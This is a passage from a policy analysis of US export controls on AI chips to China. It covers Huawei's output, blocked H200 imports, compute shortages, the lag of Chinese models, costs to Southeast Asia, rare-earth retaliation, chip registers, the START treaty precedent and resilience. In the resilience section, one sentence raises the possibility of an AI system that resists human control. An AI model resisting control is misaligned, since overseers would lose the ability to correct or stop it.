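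Huawei already has enough chips in one place for a very large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly two-thirds more than an H100 server, and has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site. But at 30 percent of its rated speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

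### The chips Beijing turned away

Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the quarter ending in July 2025, while the US licence requirement blocked sales, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. When Washington allowed sales again, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chips.

Sales of the H200 followed a similar pattern. Kessler said in July 2026 that deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Then, in the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the family that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The China sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the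 quarter.

At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. That is consistent with Washington having approved ten buyers and with a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. At the same price, those would cost $15 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so the 600,000 figure may be too high or may include chips Nvidia had not yet counted as sold.

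If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing kept out about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will make all year. American controls did not directly cause that part of China's shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Chinese officials tied some import approvals to minimum purchases of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. They seem to be using foreign chips as a stopgap while protecting the market for domestic ones. Washington's reversals over the H20 must have strengthened the case for that policy.

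### What Chinese companies report

In November 2026 DeepSeek limited free users' daily use and cut off their long conversations to save computing power, according to reports cited in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). Huxiu reports that a compute shortage led Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, to stop accepting new members after it released Kimi K3. The chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, and across the industry answering users' questions is taking chips away from training. Developers have slowed the release of their best models and raised prices.

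The remote access rule has made companies more pessimistic. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300s in Indonesia. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate their chip shortages. Complaining about chips can excuse a late model or persuade Beijing to let in more H200s. Popular free services also ration their users in countries that face no export controls. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services still rose 53 percent in a year, to about $9 billion in the July–September quarter, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Its capital spending rose 60 percent. Moonshot's decision to turn away new members is more convincing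 than any of the warnings, because the company is giving up revenue.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted this pattern. RAND argued that China could find enough chips for a few important projects, but that the shortage would limit how many leading developers China had, how many models they could train at once and how widely they could offer them.

### Training on Chinese chips

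The future of the controls depends a great deal on whether Chinese developers can train models on Huawei's chips, not just run them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. After the remarks leaked, Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked them against the chips' specifications and found the four-to-one ratio about right for running models. For training a frontier model, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascends, so Liang's 16,000 would replace only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

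The best evidence of large-scale training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights on each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham estimates that the training took 33 days. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the details, but the reported figures are consistent with one another. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

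Kimi K3 is a stronger model and probably needed a little over twice as much compute. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could repeat K3's main training run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. The main run may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute, so a developer would need the Huawei cluster for much of a year.

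The leading Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for their most important training. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Among the notable developers covered in Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, only Zhipu has documented training on Huawei chips. That proves little by itself, since at least 40 percent of top models come with no information about hardware, and a developer that relied on smuggled Nvidia chips would be unlikely to disclose it.

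### How far behind are the models?

Most measures of the gap compare the best models with published weights, which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1.

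Some Western commentators put China closer than this and, according to Cunningham, have described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a frontier-class model. Comparisons based on open weights also miss any Chinese model whose weights are secret. Chan reported that Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November. Independent tests of it will be a useful check on these averages.

A lag of months looks surprisingly short for a country with a tenth of the compute. According to the AI Futures Project, this is partly because a model's quality depends on the compute in one project, not the national total. American chips are spread over many companies, and OpenAI had only 5 to 10 percent of the world's chips.

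The lag caused by a compute gap also depends on the pace of progress. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about six times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows roughly thirtyfold a year. If a Chinese developer uses the same methods as the leader and its compute grows at the same rate, its lag in years is ln(gap) ÷ ln(30), where the gap is the leader's training compute divided by the Chinese developer's.

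| Chinese developer's training compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| A half of the leader's | 2.4 months |
| A fifth | 5.7 months |
| A tenth | 8.1 months |
| A twentieth | 10.6 months |

With threefold algorithmic progress, the lags would be about a quarter longer. The same calculation in reverse shows that the measured lags of four to ten months correspond to 3 to 17 times less compute per training run. That is consistent with controls that limit compute, but also with a poorer industry that would have lagged anyway, or with a larger compute gap whose effect distillation has partly offset.

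The calculation also suggests that a partial control would delay a rival only briefly. Halving the rival's compute would set it back by less than three months. Whether that delay is worth having depends on how the leader uses it.

### Three readings of the evidence

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that export controls are constraining Chinese AI and will constrain it more over time. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, while Chinese demand kept growing. People who hold this view accept that some chips get past the controls and that the effect on models takes years to appear. The American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the Soviet bloc in acquiring technology but did not stop it.

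The evidence on chips supports this reading well. The 600,000 H200s count against it, since a government desperate for compute would presumably have let them in. Beijing may have decided to accept a shortage now for the sake of independence later. If so, Washington is gaining less influence from the shortage than it hoped for.

Others think the controls delayed China only briefly and gave its chipmakers their biggest customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are starting to train them. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. Cunningham thinks that China is approaching "practical self-sufficiency", with a substantial loss of efficiency, and that the controls increasingly affect how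 Chinese developers build models rather than whether they can.

The controls have surely increased demand for Huawei's chips, but it is much less clear that they created China's drive for chip independence. That drive began years before the controls and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, continued when Washington reopened H200 sales. If access to good chips did not weaken it, the controls may not have strengthened it much. The industry's sales also overstate its progress toward independence, because Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

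A third group says that the policy has never been properly tried. Smuggled chips and computing power rented from foreign companies supplied perhaps half of China's compute, and the agency in charge had a handful of officers abroad. Much of this is true, but supporters of this view can explain away any disappointing result by asking for more enforcement. A fair test of the policy has to include some leakage, because that is part of how the policy works in practice.

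On the evidence to December 2026, the controls have clearly reduced the number and quality of chips in China, and have probably reduced how much Chinese companies can offer their users. They have probably also delayed the best Chinese models by some months, though how many is uncertain. They have not stopped China from getting enough compute to train large models, and Huawei's chip production makes it unlikely that they ever will.

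### What to look for in 2027

| Reading | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls bind | China's share of world compute falls; Huawei makes 2 percent or less of Nvidia's compute; the lag in models slowly grows | Huawei keeps its 4 percent without foreign memory |
| They bought little and helped Chinese industry | Chinese memory replaces the stockpile; a leading developer trains its best model on Chinese chips; the lag stays the same or shrinks | Huawei's output drops when the stockpile ends; the best models still need Nvidia |
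| Nobody enforced them properly | The lag jumps if officials stop the rentals and smuggling, and otherwise barely changes | Rentals and smuggling fall sharply but Chinese models keep pace |

The most useful figure is the number of Ascend chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It was about 240,000 for 2026, and CXMT's capacity to make this memory should nearly double during 2027. If Huawei's total output still falls well below 1.5 million, much of the apparent self-sufficiency depended on foreign parts.

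The remote access rule will test the third reading. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Models released that spring may have been trained mostly before the deadline, so those released in the second half of the year will be better evidence. If Chinese developers lost every rented chip, their total compute would fall by about 38 percent, and the formula above gives a delay of under two months. The delay could be much longer for a company such as Moonshot if it did most of its training abroad. By the same formula, a developer that lost four-fifths of its training compute would fall almost six months further behind.

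Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six. That would be a large effect for the rental rule alone, but American companies are also restricting distillation, so Chinese developers face limits on chips, rented compute and the outputs of American models at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes. If the lag reaches nine months, supporters of chip controls will be tempted to credit the controls with all of it. To separate the causes, analysts would need to know how much compute Chinese developers lost and which chips they used for their next models, and developers have good reasons to keep both secret.

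## Costs, fairness and the clash between rivalry and safety

Even if the export controls worked exactly as intended, with no smuggling and a long American lead, companies would still lose sales, China could retaliate, and other countries would live under rules they didn't write. It would also be unclear whether the lead had made anyone safer.

### What the controls cost

Nvidia's clearest losses came in spring 2025, after the US government suddenly required licences for the H20. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. It could not ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American companies.

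Sales to other customers have since more than replaced the lost revenue. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. At that rate, it takes just over eight days to bring in the $10.5 billion of lost sales. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). As long as chip factories and packaging plants are full, refusing a Chinese order mostly frees capacity for other customers.

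That reply would fail if demand for AI chips dropped below supply, because refused sales would then be real losses. It also never applied to the H20s that Nvidia had already made for China, since few other customers wanted such a slow chip.

Most of the costs of the remote access rule fall on Southeast Asia. Nvidia has reportedly stopped AI chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell, Super Micro and other server makers were told to suspend theirs (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Lenders have hesitated too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest is $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. Bankers in Singapore expect lending for AI chips in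 the region to slow for six to twelve months.

The four loans equal about a sixth of the more than $49 billion that data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed since 2023, and nobody has reported a cancelled deal. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a more pessimistic former manager of a Malaysian project, who said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But the manager added that operators may have reserved extra electricity to lock in its price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

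Supporters of the rule can answer that the delays are intended, because many of these data centres were going to serve the customers Washington wants to exclude. Banks have also become unpaid enforcers, with more people to check who a data centre's tenants are than BIS could ever hire. Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to the Bridge loan, and a breach could let the lenders declare a default, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). Other lenders want to see an American licence before they release money for chips, The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports.

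The rule catches harmless projects too, though. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The rule also presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose who owns it. A borrower with nothing to hide may therefore wait months for a licence. Faster licensing would remove much of this burden without weakening the control.

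### Retaliation and trade deals

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and factory machines. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them in response to President Trump's tariffs. A month later Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The US government then stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China, and lifted the ban in early July after China agreed to release more rare earths. It also allowed H20 sales to China again that month.

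China went further on 9 October 2025, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The measure closely resembled the American rule that covers chips made in Taiwan. It came ten days after BIS extended its Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, and each government suspended its new measure for a year.

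Dropping the chip controls would not remove this threat. China introduced its April licences in response to tariffs, and in 2010 it held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Refineries outside China would reduce the danger, but they take years to build. Until then, a government planning a new chip control has to expect it to lead to a shortage of magnets.

Trading away a control can be reasonable if its purpose is to stay ahead of China. Officials can decide that keeping car factories open at home matters more than preventing a few months of extra progress in China. But a safety rule also protects people who have no say in the negotiation. Suppose a government bans the training of models that could help design a pathogen, then exempts one Chinese developer in exchange for magnets. An outbreak would spread beyond the two countries that made the deal. Other developers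 would also want exemptions, and those at home would ask why they should still obey the ban.

Officials may also start writing controls to have something to bargain with. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the American draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March. Anyone buying more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from their own government. They would also have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI, which would not make data centres abroad any safer. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that Washington wanted the rule for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

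Bargaining over chip controls doesn't always weaken safety. If China accepted monitoring of its data centres in return for better chips, both sides of the deal would concern the same danger. Congress can make it harder to trade a control for unrelated concessions by writing the control into statute, as the AI Overwatch Act would do for Blackwell chips. But the president then couldn't offer those chips in exchange for monitoring either.

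### Countries with no say

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. The Malaysian government had no vote on the American rule that now governs much of this industry. On 24 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on its blacklist, three of them listed under Malaysia. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, so a company could lose its premises in Johor because of an American decision.

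The rule also favours American companies, which are exempt from the new destination licences. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (Tan, 2026) describes the market shifting towards them as a result. But they may not build in Malaysia either, because in November Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas. Kenanga Research estimates that the plan could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity (Xinhua, *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring*, 2026).

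Malaysians can still use AI under the rule. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur, for example, can rent H100s from Amazon. But the rule makes it harder for a Malaysian company to own the machines, earn the profits and decide who may use them. That matters a good deal to a government that has based much of its industrial policy on data centres, or that fears Washington may someday tell Amazon to cut off access.

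The best defence of the rule is that every exporter decides who may buy its strategic goods. Singapore and Malaysia let Chinese companies rent chips that Washington had barred from China, and could expect American objections eventually. Malaysia also says it doesn't want to be used to evade the controls.

This is a decent answer for an export control but a poor one for a worldwide safety regime, which would need Malaysian police and inspectors to enforce it for decades. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and those countries can join the international agency that carries out the inspections. Governments affected by the chip rule get only a public comment period. A compute regime could make an offer similar to the treaty's, such as guaranteed capacity to run approved models and a seat on the body that sets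 the thresholds.

### Power over other people's computers

The March draft would have required companies buying more than 1,000 GB300s to disclose a data centre's purpose, business model and tenants, and even the architecture of the models they planned to train there, according to Fudan University. This information would be valuable to rivals. Even a log of chip-hours with no content can reveal that a company is preparing a new model, and a register of chip locations would be a useful target list in a war.

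The power to switch computers off is more worrying. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. If chips needed a continually renewed licence to run, whoever issued the licences could cut off a hospital or a newspaper in the same way, and a local court might have no one it could order to restore service.

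A high threshold protects most people from this. The 758 H100s that the remote access rule allows cost about $19 million, so a register of clusters above that size would list no private individuals and few small companies. Banks already report much more about ordinary customers than such a register would.

But a threshold meant to stop a dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 758 H100s would have to fall to three or four within three years. That is half of an ordinary server, so the register would include university departments and small software firms. A government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival can leave its limit alone, because the frontier keeps moving up. Restraint therefore threatens privacy more than rivalry does, unless governments also restrict the research that makes small clusters powerful, which is intrusive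 in its own way.

Some of the danger comes from giving every power to one office. Legislators could give the register to one agency and the power to disable chips to another, and require a court order for each use. Rival states could use hardware that requires keys from both governments. The safest option is not to build a switch at all, because none of these measures would stop a government that ignores its own courts.

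### Staying ahead or slowing everyone

When the remote access rule came out, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Protecting that lead is a different aim from preventing anyone, including American companies, from building a dangerous model. The two aims differ in almost everything except the tools they need. Both call for registers, location checks and customer checks, and Barnett argues that steering, slowing and halting AI need largely the same infrastructure.

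| | Keeping a lead over China | Restraining dangerous AI everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Partners needed | Chipmaking allies | Chipmaking allies and China |
| Who accepts limits | Chinese companies | Every frontier developer |
| Who reads the records | American officials | Inspectors accepted by both sides |
| Tolerable leakage | A fair amount | Very little |
| A dangerous model trained in California | Outside the aim | A failure |

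A lead in AI could improve safety if the leading country were willing to give some of it up. A country six months ahead can pause for nearly six months without being overtaken. But the US government has not promised to use its lead this way, and if American companies keep racing, export controls do not delay the first dangerous model.

Supporters of export controls can still argue that the controls build enforcement capacity for a later agreement. BIS is hiring inspectors, Nvidia has written software to locate its chips, and Malaysian officials are learning to check who rents a data centre. A treaty would need all of this, and none of it existed five years ago. Controls also give China more reason to accept inspectors in return for access to chips than it would have if it could buy any chip freely.

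The opposing argument is that the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. China's government treats American tracking devices as a security threat and would be unlikely to accept them later under a treaty. The controls also encourage owners of smuggled chips to hide them, because registering the chips would expose their suppliers to prosecution. A country that has already lost access to chips has a strong reason to keep a secret reserve. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

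### The precedent of START

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991 after nine years of on-and-off talks. Each side told the other how many long-range missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, and permanent teams watched the gates of missile factories in Votkinsk and in Utah. The successor treaty, New START, gave every missile a unique number and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

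The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections without first trusting each other. While they negotiated, each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other, and the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Those restrictions lasted until 1994. This history is strong evidence against the idea that a chip embargo makes a treaty impossible.

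START also gives only partial support to the argument about machinery. Verification relied heavily on spy satellites and very little on CoCom's lists and licences. Both countries had built the satellites to watch each other without permission, and from 1972 their treaties forbade interfering with them. The equivalents for chips are satellite images of data centres and records of factory output, which a government can collect without its rival's help. Tracking software that reports to an American company looks more like CoCom. China would probably want to help design anything that ran inside its own data centres, so the engineering experience from export controls may carry over without the devices themselves.

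Chips are also harder to monitor than missiles.

| | Missiles under New START | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 800 launchers and bombers a side | Tens of millions worldwide |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Normal use | Waiting | Constant civilian work |
| Forbidden act | Having too many | Running the wrong program |
| Effect of cheating a little | Small | Possibly one complete training run |
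| Balance between the sides | Roughly equal | United States far ahead |

Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles by counting them, but counting chips doesn't show what the chips will be used for. Barnett suggests a last resort closer to the nuclear model, in which states switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be easy to verify, but states would give up every useful service the chips provide, whereas a state that scraps a missile loses no income.

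The unequal starting point may be the biggest political obstacle to a treaty. Moscow and Washington could accept the same limit on weapons because they already had about the same number. A treaty that froze today's chip stocks would leave China permanently behind, while equal limits would require American companies to give up most of their advantage. Export controls are meant to widen this gap, so the better they work, the harder it is to find terms both sides would sign.

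Inspections can also lapse, as they did under New START. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Each side could still make a fair guess at the other's arsenal from satellites and years of exchanged data. But a chip register would be nearly useless after three years without inspections, because most of the world's compute would be new.

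### Strengthening defences instead

If access to dangerous models can't be limited for long, societies could prepare to live with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to "become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models behave well and limiting their spread. Resilience could include fixing hospital software before attackers find its flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or testing sewage for new viruses.

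Resilience avoids several of the objections to chip controls. Malaysia can screen orders for synthetic DNA without permission from Washington, China has little reason to retaliate against a better vaccine factory, and nobody needs to see inside a company's data centre. Resilience also protects against harm from models that are already public.

Adapting to AI takes time, however. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Some defences may never be good enough, for example against a pathogen that spreads faster than factories can produce a vaccine, or against an AI system that resists human control. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the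 research papers AI agents produced in their first tests. If AI takes over AI research sooner than Kapoor and colleagues expect, institutions that need ten years to adapt won't have that long.

The two approaches do not compete mainly for money. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". That is about 55 times the budget BIS requested for 2027, although the money has been committed rather than spent.

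Chip controls can help defenders by delaying followers from reaching the leader's present ability, which gives defenders time to repair software and stock medicines. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they criticize people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe.

The two do compete when a control takes chips away from defenders. A bank in Jakarta that wants to use AI to search its software for flaws needs a lot of inference, perhaps more than criminals, who only have to find one flaw. A rule that makes every chip in Indonesia slow and expensive to obtain would hinder the bank, but limits on large training runs would not. A government that wants both kinds of protection should therefore aim its controls at training new frontier models, and make it easy for other countries to run models for their own defense.
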